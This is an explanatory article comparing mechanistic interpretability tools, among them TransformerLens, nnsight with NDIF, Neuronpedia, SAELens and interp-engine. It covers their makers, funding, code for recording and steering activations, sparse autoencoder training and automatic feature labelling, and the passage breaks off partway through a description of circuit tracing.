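# Neuronpedia compared with TransformerLens, nnsight, NDIF and Goodfire Ember

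## The tools, who makes them and who uses them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers try to work out which algorithms a language model learned during training by examining its parameters and internal values. Interpretability software has to expose the numbers a model computes between input and output, let researchers change them, and help people make sense of thousands of them at once.

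The main tools for this work in December 2026 are:

- the code libraries TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens, sae_vis and circuit-tracer
- the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service
- Neuronpedia, a public website and database
- the platform of the company Goodfire, which first offered a product named Ember and now offers its successor, Silico

Most of the work concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or change the models' internal computation.

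### What a researcher does with a model

GPT-2 Small is an old OpenAI model that runs on a laptop. Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it splits the text into ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. The numbers are activations, the general name for anything a model computes internally while processing text.

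The researcher first records the residual stream at one layer. The introductory example for nnsight does this in a few lines of Python and returns ten lists of 768 numbers. The researcher specifies where to record by naming a hook point, a place in the model where a tool can read or change activations. In the current version of TransformerLens, `blocks.0.hook_in` is the hook point for the residual stream as it enters the first layer.

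Those 7,680 numbers are hard for a person to interpret, because a model tends to spread one concept over many numbers and to use each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites them in a more readable form. In the version that Northeastern University teaches its students, the SAE turns 768 numbers into a list of 16,384, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original 768 from that list. Because only a few entries can be active at once, an entry often matches something people can name, such as medical terms or positive sentiment. Each entry is called a feature and corresponds to one direction among the activations. To learn what a feature stands for, the researcher opens its feature dashboard, a page showing the texts that activate it most, the output words it promotes and how often it is active. Suppose one feature active on the Eiffel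 Tower sentence has a dashboard full of texts about Paris.

So far this is only a correlation. To test it, the researcher runs the model on a different sentence, perhaps "My favourite city is", and adds the direction of the Paris feature to the residual stream during the run. Any deliberate change like this is an intervention, and adding a direction to push the output one way is steering. If the continuation shifts towards Paris, the feature has some influence on what the model writes. If nothing changes, the label may be wrong, or the later layers may not use that feature here. Google PAIR, a Google research group, explains that lowering a feature's value makes the model express the concept less. Neuronpedia has a steering demo on its home page that uses a feature for cats.

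### The tools and their makers

A user can do these steps on a private machine, on a shared academic computer, on a public website or through a company. The table groups the tools by these four options.

| Layer | Tools | Makers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library on the user's machine | TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens, sae_vis, circuit-tracer | Independent developers, Northeastern University, Decode Research, Anthropic Fellows | Users supply the hardware; the software is free |
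| Shared computing service | NDIF | Northeastern University with the University of Illinois | US National Science Foundation |
| Public database and website | Neuronpedia | Decode Research | Grants and donations |
| Commercial product | Ember (public interface now closed), Silico | Goodfire | Investors and customers |

TransformerLens is the oldest of the libraries. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. On the project page, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" because there was good software for using and training models but very little for studying how they work internally. The library's core features follow Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. Nanda meant the library for people outside large laboratories, and argues that they can solve many important problems with a small model in a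 free online notebook. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the code repository's creation date as 26 August 2022 and its licence as MIT, which allows anyone to use, change and resell the code.

Other people have since maintained the library, with one lead engineer at a time and short-term funding. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer and not a researcher, describes in *TransformerLens 2.0* taking over as part-time primary maintainer in April 2024. Meyer spent the first month clearing about 30 contributions, many of which had waited a long time for a reply. In 2025 Meyer sought up to $30,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, to rebuild the way the library loads models, including $10,000 for two months of Meyer's own time and $3,000 for a mentee. Nanda paid for the two months, and Meyer later reported funding for full-time work through the end of the year. Jonah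 Larson, another software engineer, became primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced the rebuilt library on 17 April, with support for 48 model architectures and about 9,000 models.

nnsight and NDIF come as a pair. nnsight is a library for reading and changing the internals of any model built in PyTorch, the most common toolkit for neural networks. NDIF is a service that runs nnsight code on models too large for the user's own computer. A researcher can develop an experiment on a small local model and then send the same code to a large remote one. A group at Northeastern University that includes Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Bau develops both. nnsight's repository dates from October 2023 and carries the MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, and its makers released version 0.8.4 in late November 2026. NDIF runs on Delta, a computing cluster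 at the University of Illinois that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds. Anyone in the world may use nnsight on their own hardware, but the NSF-funded machines are for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025) say in *NNsight and NDIF* that they built the service because few groups could afford to host the largest models, and interpretability research was falling behind as a result. A later abstract from the project, *NDIF*, reports that across 184 recent interpretability studies, the models researchers commonly analysed trailed frontier systems by 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. NDIF also offers Workbench, a web application for people who do not write code.

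Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. These neurons are the model's own internal units, as distinct from features found by an SAE. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how the site soon grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation, which a language model scored. Lin hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately.

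The game collected over 10,000 explanations from players, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. However, the scoring had a known tendency to give too little weight to context. For a neuron that fired on "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" could score higher than the better one, "cat with a color before it". Some early supporters also doubted the game's purpose. On the project's Manifund funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, one commenter enjoyed the game but could not see how naming neurons would help AI safety, and asked whether the network could write the explanations itself. Lin answered that GPT-4 already did, but not very well.

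Neuronpedia's first grant on Manifund was $2,500, from a donor who estimated the market cost of the work at $10,000 to $20,000. By 9 February 2024 Lin had spent all the outside funding and was paying the bills personally. Lin worked with the researcher Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, to put about 295,000 feature dashboards online. Lin concluded that the game addressed only one part of one research question, closed it and turned the site into a service for researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from advanced AI, then supported the new version. In March 2024 Neuronpedia opened a programming interface (API) that let researchers use its data and tools from their own code.

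Lin released Neuronpedia's code on 31 March 2025, along with more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models, over 60 million features and similar objects, and over 50 million explanations. Decode Research's donation page describes both as MIT-licensed, so a laboratory can run a private copy with its own models. By late 2026 the public site listed more than 40 models. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) names Decode Research as the site's operator and Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that formally receives its donations, and says there is no current plan to make money from the site. Its listed supporters now include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. The site is intended for researchers who would rather not build their own displays and servers, and for anyone else who wants to look inside a model. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* promises free tools that need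 "no setup and no GPU".

Decode Research also maintains SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs. The citation on the SAELens site dates the library to 2024 and credits Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. Chanin now leads its development, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Decode Research also collaborated on circuit-tracer, a library that produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that influenced one another as a model produced a particular output. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme led the project, and Anthropic released the library as open source in May 2025. Neuronpedia hosts the page where users explore the graphs.

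sae_vis does a narrower job. Anthropic had published feature dashboards for its own SAEs, and Callum McDougall wrote sae_vis so that other researchers could produce similar pages for theirs. Neuronpedia built its first SAE dashboards on it in early 2024. McDougall is also the author of the interpretability tutorials in ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research.

Goodfire is the only commercial maker in the group and by far the richest. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a social purpose. In February 2026 it announced a $150 million funding round led by B Capital, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for inspecting models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. The platform is meant for companies and for scientists who want to learn what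 a model has discovered. Goodfire reports using interpretability to halve one language model's hallucinations, and finding a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers inside a biological model built by Prima Mente. Its earlier work was closer to the open tools. It trained an SAE on the residual stream of Meta's Llama 3 and used the SAE's features for steering. Neuronpedia hosts a later Goodfire SAE, for Llama 3.3 70B.

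### Evidence on who uses them

The best evidence that TransformerLens is useful is how much other work depends on it. In a 2025 comment on the Manifund page, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Decode Research. McDougall used it to write ARENA's interpretability exercises and, on the same page, called it invaluable to the course. The repository had 954 GitHub stars (users' public bookmarks) in May 2024 and 2,593 in a later, undated count on SourcePulse's *TransformerLens*. DepScope's *transformer_lens* (2026) recorded 19,775 weekly downloads on 17 April 2026, the day version 3.0 came out.

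DepScope's *nnsight* (2026) listed 6,807 weekly downloads for nnsight on 20 March 2026, about a third as many. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* showed 951 stars for nnsight around mid-2026 and 45 for the server software behind NDIF. The server's star count is a poor guide to NDIF's popularity, since users send jobs to the server and have no reason to install it. NDIF lists 32 papers on research done with the service, but the list is probably incomplete because the team relies partly on authors to report their work.

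SAELens had 1,220 stars in an undated count on SourcePulse's *SAELens* page, and Neuronpedia's code had 794 in April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Most visitors to Neuronpedia never need its code, so the star count again leaves out most of the use. The organisations that publish through the site are a better sign of its use. Its list of releases includes work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Fudan University, and Northeastern University uses it in teaching even though the university develops the rival nnsight and NDIF. In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced 1.3 million community explanations of neurons, but that figure doesn't show how many people wrote them.

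None of these figures can be used to rank the tools by number of users. Downloads may come from an automatic test that reinstalls a package every night, and installing one library also downloads the libraries it depends on. One researcher may therefore account for hundreds of downloads, while a class of students exploring features on Neuronpedia adds none. The figures for TransformerLens and nnsight use the same measure from the same source, but they compare an ordinary week in March with the week of a major release. Goodfire's announcement gives no user count and only names partners such as Microsoft, Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. A contract with one of them could cover a single team or a whole company, and a paid seat requires a budget decision, unlike a visit to a free website.

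## Reading and changing a model on your own machines

One job from the Eiffel Tower example is to record GPT-2 Small's residual stream as it leaves layer 6, then run the sentence again with a vector added at the same place. The vector could be the direction of the Paris feature. Layer 6 is the seventh of the model's twelve layers because the tools count from zero.

PyTorch can read and change a model's internal outputs without any extra library. A programmer attaches a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model finishes running, which can copy that part's output or replace it. The programmer has to find the right part of the model, write the function and remove the hook afterwards, because a forgotten hook keeps affecting every later run. Interpretability libraries handle these steps. They differ mainly in whose version of the model they run and how they name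 its parts.

### TransformerLens

In TransformerLens 3, the job looks like this:

```python
text = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")

logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(text)
before = cache["blocks.6.hook_out"]

def steer(activation, hook):
    return activation + vector

steered = bridge.run_with_hooks(
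    text, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_out", steer)])
```

`run_with_cache` runs the model once and stores its activations under their hook names. `run_with_hooks` runs the model and passes the activation at a named point through the user's function. The name `blocks.6.hook_out` refers to the same point in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma.

Until April 2026, TransformerLens achieved this uniformity by converting every model's weights to fit its own general transformer, `HookedTransformer`. Developers had to extend `HookedTransformer` for each new architecture, and any difference from the original model could cause bugs. According to Larson, the library fell behind in supporting new models, and the number of open requests for them kept growing. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families.

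Small departures can matter more in a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, where a gate at each layer sends every token to a few of several sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can make the gate choose a different sub-network, which changes the results by much more than the rounding error. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* puts the standard deviation of the absolute error in Mixtral's logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) at about 0.002, but this figure gives little idea of the error on the few tokens where the gate switched.

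TransformerLens 3.0 loads the original model from Hugging Face Transformers, the standard open library of model code, and wraps it in an adapter. The adapter maps the model's parts onto a common set (embedding, attention, normalisation and so on) and attaches hook points with uniform names. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture instead of reimplementing the model, and a test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. According to the project page, the number of supported architectures has since risen from 48 to more than 50.

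The new design still has gaps. TransformerLens' migration guide lists four loading options that the bridge lacks, including the one for spreading a model over several GPUs, and describes the replacement as unsettled. The old `HookedTransformer` still works throughout version 3, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version. They have also suspended its acceptance tests because of a fault in the test system, so changes to the old code go in "essentially untested" at that level, according to TransformerLens' *Contributing*. A researcher who needs to reproduce an old result is safer installing the exact version that produced it.

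Old hook names such as `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` still work as aliases, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both the attention output and the residual stream after attention. If the stream enters a layer as (3, 1, 2) and attention adds (0, 1, 0), the attention output is (0, 1, 0), but the stream afterwards is (3, 2, 2). Anyone using that hook should check which of the two it returns, because both have the same shape and a mix-up raises no error.

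### nnsight and nnterp

nnsight has no common form for models. The user writes PyTorch code against the parts of the model as its developers named them:

```python
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(text):
    resid = model.transformer.h[6].output
    before = resid.clone().save()
    resid[:] = resid + vector
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
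```

The first line in the block gets the residual stream as it leaves layer 6. The second keeps a copy. The third changes the values in place, and the model continues with the changed values. nnsight needs no adapter, so the same approach works on image models and on a researcher's own small networks. Adding `remote=True` sends the code to NDIF.

The code inside the block looks ordinary, but Python does not run it in the usual way. In the version described in the 2025 paper *NNsight and NDIF*, nnsight recorded the user's operations as an "intervention graph". Each operation became a node, "getter" edges carried values from the model into the user's calculation, and "setter" edges carried results back into the model. nnsight ran the graph after the block ended, or saved it as a file in JSON, a standard text format, and sent it to a server.

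Current versions of NNsight instead extract the code in the block, compile it and run it in a separate thread alongside the model's own, according to the library's guide for AI coding agents. When the code requests the output of layer 6, its thread pauses until the model reaches that layer. A PyTorch hook then passes the actual values to the thread, and the model pauses while the user's code reads or edits them. Users can therefore print values and write normal `if` statements that depend on them.

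This arrangement has a strict rule: the code must ask for values in the order in which the model computes them. If it asks for layer 5 and then layer 2, the thread waits for something that has already gone by, and the run stops with an error or hangs. Those failures are at least visible. Three others are easier to miss:

- **Editing a saved value.** Without `.clone()` in the example above, `before` would point to the same memory as the edited activations and would contain the steered values.
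- **Open-ended loops.** When the model generates several tokens, a loop over "all steps" keeps waiting for another one. nnsight gives a warning and skips any code after the loop.
- **Changed output formats.** In the guide from April 2026, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple, a small bundle of values, and users write `.output[0]` to take the activations out of it. The project page for nnsight 0.8.4 describes the output as a plain array. On an array, `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch, so old code given eight prompts would steer one of them and leave seven alone.

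The last problem is that experiments running Hugging Face's model code directly can change whenever Hugging Face changes that code. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that, starting with version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers returned arrays instead of tuples, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Dumas wrote nnterp to deal with this and with the naming problem. GPT-2 keeps its layers at `model.transformer.h` and Llama at `model.model.layers`, so an nnsight experiment needs editing before it runs on a second architecture. nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight that renames the parts, so that the residual stream leaving layer 6 is `model.layers_output[6]` in more than 50 model variants. The result is an array whether or not the layer returned a tuple. Whenever nnterp loads a model, it tests whether outputs have the expected shapes, attention probabilities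 add up to one, and interventions change the output. These tests caught the Transformers change on the day it came out.

Dumas calls them sanity checks, not guarantees, and they would not catch a wrong value with the right shape. Access to attention probabilities is the weakest part, because it depends on variable names inside the Hugging Face code and needs a slower method of computing attention. nnsight's built-in cache also keeps the original names instead of the uniform ones, according to nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices*. The same guide recommends ending a run as soon as the last needed layer has finished, which often makes it two to five times faster.

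TransformerLens 3 and nnterp both put uniform component names on the original model. Researchers previously had to choose between a rewritten model with uniform names and the exact model with inconsistent ones. TransformerLens offers more ready-made hook points, including separate ones for each attention head's internal values. nnsight works with models that have no adapter.

### interp-engine

All of these libraries usually run on Hugging Face Transformers, whose code favours flexibility over speed. Inference engines are programs that run models fast for many requests at once. The leading open-source ones are vLLM and SGLang. Their speed matters for large jobs. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of recording activations on 3 billion tokens, which would take about a year of continuous GPU time at 100 tokens per second.

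The methods that make an inference engine fast also make it difficult to record inside the engine. vLLM mixes tokens from many requests into one pass through the model, so a tool has to work out which rows of numbers belong to which request before it records or steers anything. vLLM can also use CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it, and ordinary PyTorch hooks do not run during a replay. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that builds recording and steering into the replayed sequence, with a small slowdown.

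interp-engine is Neuronpedia's answer to the same difficulty. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, released it on 31 August after building it to run the site's own steering, activation and circuit-tracing services. It uses vLLM by default and adds 34 standard hook points, with the same names from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. They include points for newer models that keep several residual streams side by side.

For this job, a user picks the hook point `resid_post` on a diagram of the model at interp-engine.org and copies the code for it. The site's GPU sizer works out the smallest GPU set-up that will fit the chosen model and hook points. Lin's example uses Qwen 3.6-27B with access to `resid_post` and the attention points. The user can choose the `vllm-static` backend, which is the fastest but needs more GPU memory.

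Using vLLM raises a problem similar to the old one with TransformerLens, because vLLM has its own implementations of the models, which can differ from Hugging Face's. Lin compared interp-engine's outputs with those of Transformers and other interpretability tools on more than 50 models, and reports finding several wrong outputs in the other tools and helping to fix them. The comparison scripts are in the project's repository. Outputs need to match, but this doesn't establish that recorded activations match too, so those need to be compared separately.

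The table lists where each tool keeps the residual stream leaving layer 6 of GPT-2.

| Tool | Name of the location | Model code that runs |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.6.hook_resid_post` | The library's own rewrite |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.6.hook_out` | Hugging Face |
| nnsight | `model.transformer.h[6].output` | Usually Hugging Face |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[6]` | Hugging Face, through nnsight |
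| interp-engine | `resid_post` at layer 6 | vLLM by default |

### Same predictions, different activations

By default, the old TransformerLens changed a model's weights when loading it, in ways that altered the model's activations but not its predictions. These changes simplify some analyses, such as direct logit attribution, which splits the score of a predicted word into contributions from each layer.

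The first change concerns layer normalisation. Before each main computation, GPT-2 rescales the residual stream. For a list of numbers x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number from a list γ and adds a learned number from a list β. A weight matrix W and a bias b then act on the result:

y = (x̂ diag(γ) + β)W + b

Here diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out the bracket gives

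y = x̂ (diag(γ)W) + (b + βW)

The library can therefore drop γ and β by folding them into the weights and bias, which become W' = diag(γ)W and b' = b + βW. The result y is identical, but a researcher who records the values just before the matrix now gets x̂ instead of the original model's x̂ diag(γ) + β.

Weight centring changes the residual stream itself. TransformerLens used it to subtract the mean from whatever each layer writes to the stream. This doesn't affect later computation, because normalisation begins by subtracting the mean and so removes any amount added equally to every number in the stream.

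Suppose the stream has only three numbers, (3, 1, 2). Their mean is 2, so centring gives (1, −1, 0). Both lists have a standard deviation of about 0.82, and normalisation turns both into about (1.22, −1.22, 0). Every later layer therefore receives the same input, and the model makes the same prediction.

An SAE that reads the stream directly gets different input once the stream is centred. For example, a feature might add the first two numbers, subtract 1 and output zero if the result is negative. On the original stream it gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. With the same model and sentence, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 on the centred stream, which becomes 0, so the feature is inactive.

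A steering test would not reveal the mismatch. Adding (0, 0, 3) to the two streams gives (3, 1, 5) and (1, −1, 3), and subtracting each one's mean turns both into (0, −2, 2). Steering has the same effect on both versions, so a researcher could see it work as expected and still be reading the wrong features.

Centring the stream is valid only for models that subtract the mean. Llama and many newer models divide the stream by its overall magnitude without subtracting the mean, so centring it would change their predictions.

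The old default also centred the final logits. This changes the raw scores but not the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores.

TransformerLens 3.0 keeps the original Hugging Face weights by default, and `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. This default is better because activations now match those from other tools. However, a notebook moved to the new loading call returns arrays with the same names and shapes as before but different values, so people upgrading may miss the change. An SAE trained on the old activations needs compatibility mode. For GPT-2, users can check whether the stream is centred by averaging the 768 numbers for any token. If it is, the average will be zero, apart from rounding.

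### Speed

The most direct speed comparison comes from the vLLM-Lens developers. vLLM-Lens is another vLLM plug-in, and its code is in a UK government repository. Users add an argument to an ordinary vLLM request to get the residual stream back or apply a steering vector. For the comparison, the developers used OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, to generate 1,000 completions to prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token.

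| Compared with | vLLM-Lens was faster by |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times |
| nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 times |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times |

vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording at all. For the tools based on Transformers, the developers started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run fitted in memory.

vLLM-Lens's developers acknowledge that they had tuned it on the computing cluster where they ran the test, which may have favoured it. It also does less than its rivals because it handles only the residual stream, and its developers recommend nnsight or TransformerLens for other work.

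The nnsight figure is out of date. nnsight on vLLM was slower than plain Transformers, which suggests a fault in that version rather than a limit of the design. The developers attributed most of the gap to problems that nnsight's team was already fixing. In a provisional test with the fix, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The TransformerLens figure has no version number, so it is unclear whether it describes the old design or the new one.

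For very large models, these ratios matter less than whether a tool runs at all. In a test by its developers, vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes, small classifiers that read activations, on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. The run took under four and a half minutes on four machines with four H100 GPUs each. The developers could not run nnsight's vLLM version across several machines because it ran out of memory even with small models.

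Lin reports that interp-engine's throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more than 40 times that of Transformers. Lin also reports that it was about 7 times as fast on the same model in a demonstration of Jacobian Lens, one of Neuronpedia's analysis tools, and produced the same outputs.

The figures of 40 and 8.1 do not show that interp-engine is five times faster than vLLM-Lens, because the tests used different models and tasks. Throughput counts the tokens a system handles per second across many requests, and an engine that handles requests together gains much more on that measure than on a single generation, judging by Lin's two figures. Both projects compared themselves with Transformers, but their baselines were not the same, and a poorly tuned Transformers run would inflate the ratio. Ranking the two tools would require running both on the same GPUs, with the same model and prompts, and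 recording the same activations.

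## Training, viewing and sharing features

Suppose a researcher wants readable features for the residual stream as it leaves layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model with 26 layers. The stream has 2,304 numbers per token, and the researcher chooses an SAE with 16,384 features. Someone then has to train the SAE, build a dashboard for each feature, label the features and publish them where others can find them. Separate projects handle most of these jobs.

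### Training the SAE

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the SAE's encoding and decoding steps as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of 2,304 activations, z is the list of 16,384 feature values and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. The activation function f prevents negative feature values. The simplest choice is ReLU, which sets them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

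Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss. The standard version is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks, so every active feature increases the loss.

For example, if a stream has only three numbers, (3, 1, 2), a single feature with the value 3 and the direction (1, 0.3, 0.6) rebuilds it as (3, 0.9, 1.8), with a squared error of 0.05. A second feature with the value 0.2 and the direction (0, 0.5, 1) would remove that error. If λ is 0.1, the second feature adds a penalty of 0.02, which is less than the error it removes, so using it lowers the loss. If λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1, and using it raises the loss.

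SAELens, Decode Research's training library, uses ReLU and this penalty by default. It also offers TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest feature values and need no penalty, and JumpReLU SAEs, which set feature values below a learned threshold to zero. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, its public set of SAEs for Gemma 2. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* recommends at least 2 billion tokens of text for a good JumpReLU SAE, and ideally 4 billion.

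The researcher gives SAELens a model, a hook point, a text dataset and the number of features. The library runs the text through the model, collects the activations at the hook point and trains the SAE on them. According to the same guide, training a decent SAE for a real language model typically takes hours on one A100 GPU. SAELens can also save the activations first, so later training runs don't need the model. Saving them for 2 billion tokens of Gemma's stream, at two bytes per number, would take about 9.2 terabytes of disk space.

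The guide recommends TransformerLens as the source of activations, but SAELens can also train on any language model in Hugging Face Transformers. The hook names then change: `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` becomes `transformer.h.1` for GPT-2. A finished SAE works with activations from any PyTorch tool, including nnsight:

```python
layer_12 = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    sae_id=layer_12,
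    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical")

z = sae.encode(h)
rebuilt = sae.decode(z)
```

Most SAELens users are expected to load existing SAEs rather than train new ones, and this example loads one of DeepMind's. TransformerLens briefly had its own SAE code. Meyer removed it just before version 2.0 and directed users to SAELens, which now provides the class that inserts SAEs into a TransformerLens model.

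Karvonen and colleagues found in *SAEBench* that gains on the usual proxy measures, such as loss, do not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, did slightly worse than others on those measures but were much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with size.

Real models also have no known set of correct features to check an SAE against. SynthSAEBench, which David Chanin built with SAELens, avoids this problem by using artificial activations made from about 16,000 known features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports results for five SAE designs on the benchmark. The benchmark can show that a design misses known features, but a good score applies to language models only to the extent that the artificial features resemble real ones.

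### From a local file to a public page

To build dashboards, a program runs a large collection of text through the model and the SAE, and records where each feature is active. It then groups each feature's results by how strongly the feature is active and picks sample texts from each group. It also lists the output words that each feature's direction makes more or less likely.

sae_vis does this on the researcher's own machine and writes an interactive HTML file that opens in a browser. *sae-vis* has two views. The feature view starts from one feature and shows the tokens that activate it most. The prompt view starts from one piece of text and shows which features are strongest on it. McDougall no longer actively maintains the library, and in a note on *sae-vis* suggests that users may prefer SAELens.

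Decode Research's SAEDashboard began as a separate copy of the sae_vis code. An early to-do list included running on several GPUs and splitting the features among parallel jobs. The current version handles any SAE in the SAELens library. It can also prepare data for Neuronpedia, although only Neuronpedia's own team uses that function.

A researcher who wants to examine 20 features and send them to a colleague needs only a local file. Covering every feature in the model is a much larger job. The encoder and decoder for layer 12 each have 16,384 × 2,304 weights. Together that is about 75.5 million weights, or roughly 300 megabytes at four bytes each. With one such SAE for each of Gemma's 26 layers and one dashboard per feature, there would be 425,984 dashboards, and reading them all at a minute each would take about 7,100 hours. DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, has more than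 64 million features, about 150 times as many.

Neuronpedia keeps the dashboards in a database and loads each one when a user asks for it. Users can search the explanations by meaning, so a search for "Paris" can also find a feature labelled "French capital". They can also enter their own text and see which features are most active on it. Every dashboard has its own link, and users can collect dashboards in lists or embed them in other websites. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and steering runs, so a colleague who opens a shared link doesn't have to wait for a GPU.

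The page for a feature also records how Neuronpedia made the dashboard. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the page lists the hook point `blocks.17.hook_resid_post` and a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. For a feature of Gemma 3 27B, the sample was 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. A feature active once in a million tokens would have around three examples in the first sample and 122 in the second, so users should check these figures before relying on the dashboard of a rare feature.

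Live testing helps when the stored examples are too few or too similar. The user types a sentence, and Neuronpedia runs the model and shows where the feature is active. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, a GPT-2 feature that seemed to be about Star Wars was active on the names in a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. For the Paris feature, a useful test would include sentences about Lyon, London and Paris Hilton.

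Researchers who want Neuronpedia to host their SAEs fill in a short form. Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* promises a reply within 72 hours and describes the upload as somewhat manual. Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope and its successor through the site. OpenAI has released an SAE for GPT-2 Small there, and OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has released its SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Users can download all the activations, explanations and settings in bulk. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) asks researchers to use these downloads instead of requesting features one at a time through the API, which limits the number of requests per user.

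### Automatic explanations

People cannot label millions of features by hand, so Neuronpedia has a language model write most of the explanations. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a method that gives the labelling model 24 tokens of text around each point where the feature is strongest, the token at that point, and the ten output words that the feature promotes most. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the output words help with features that make the model produce a particular word next. The texts that activate such a feature may have little in common except what follows them.

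These labels can mislead. GPT-4o mini labeled one Gemma 2 feature on Neuronpedia "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it "dashboard". Only the second label would lead a user to expect the feature to activate on a sentence about a car's dashboard, and a live test on such a sentence would show which label is right. A 24-token excerpt can also leave out what activates a feature, such as a name on the previous page. Many labels have no score because scoring them costs even more than writing them.

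The label may also be correct but too general to be useful. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer is a model trained only on Python code, with most of its weights set to zero to make it easier to study. Lin and colleagues report that the usual labelling methods gave its neurons explanations such as "snippets of code". They wrote a new method for Python, which produced more specific labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to show the strongest positive and negative activations separately, because both carry meaning in this model.

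### Tracing how features interact

A dashboard describes one feature at a time. circuit-tracer shows how features combine to produce one output, in an attribution graph. It works in five steps:

1. **Replace.** Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. circuit-tracer represents the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder has the same formula as an SAE, but it reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out. An "error node" holds whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
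2. **Freeze.** The library runs the prompt and holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
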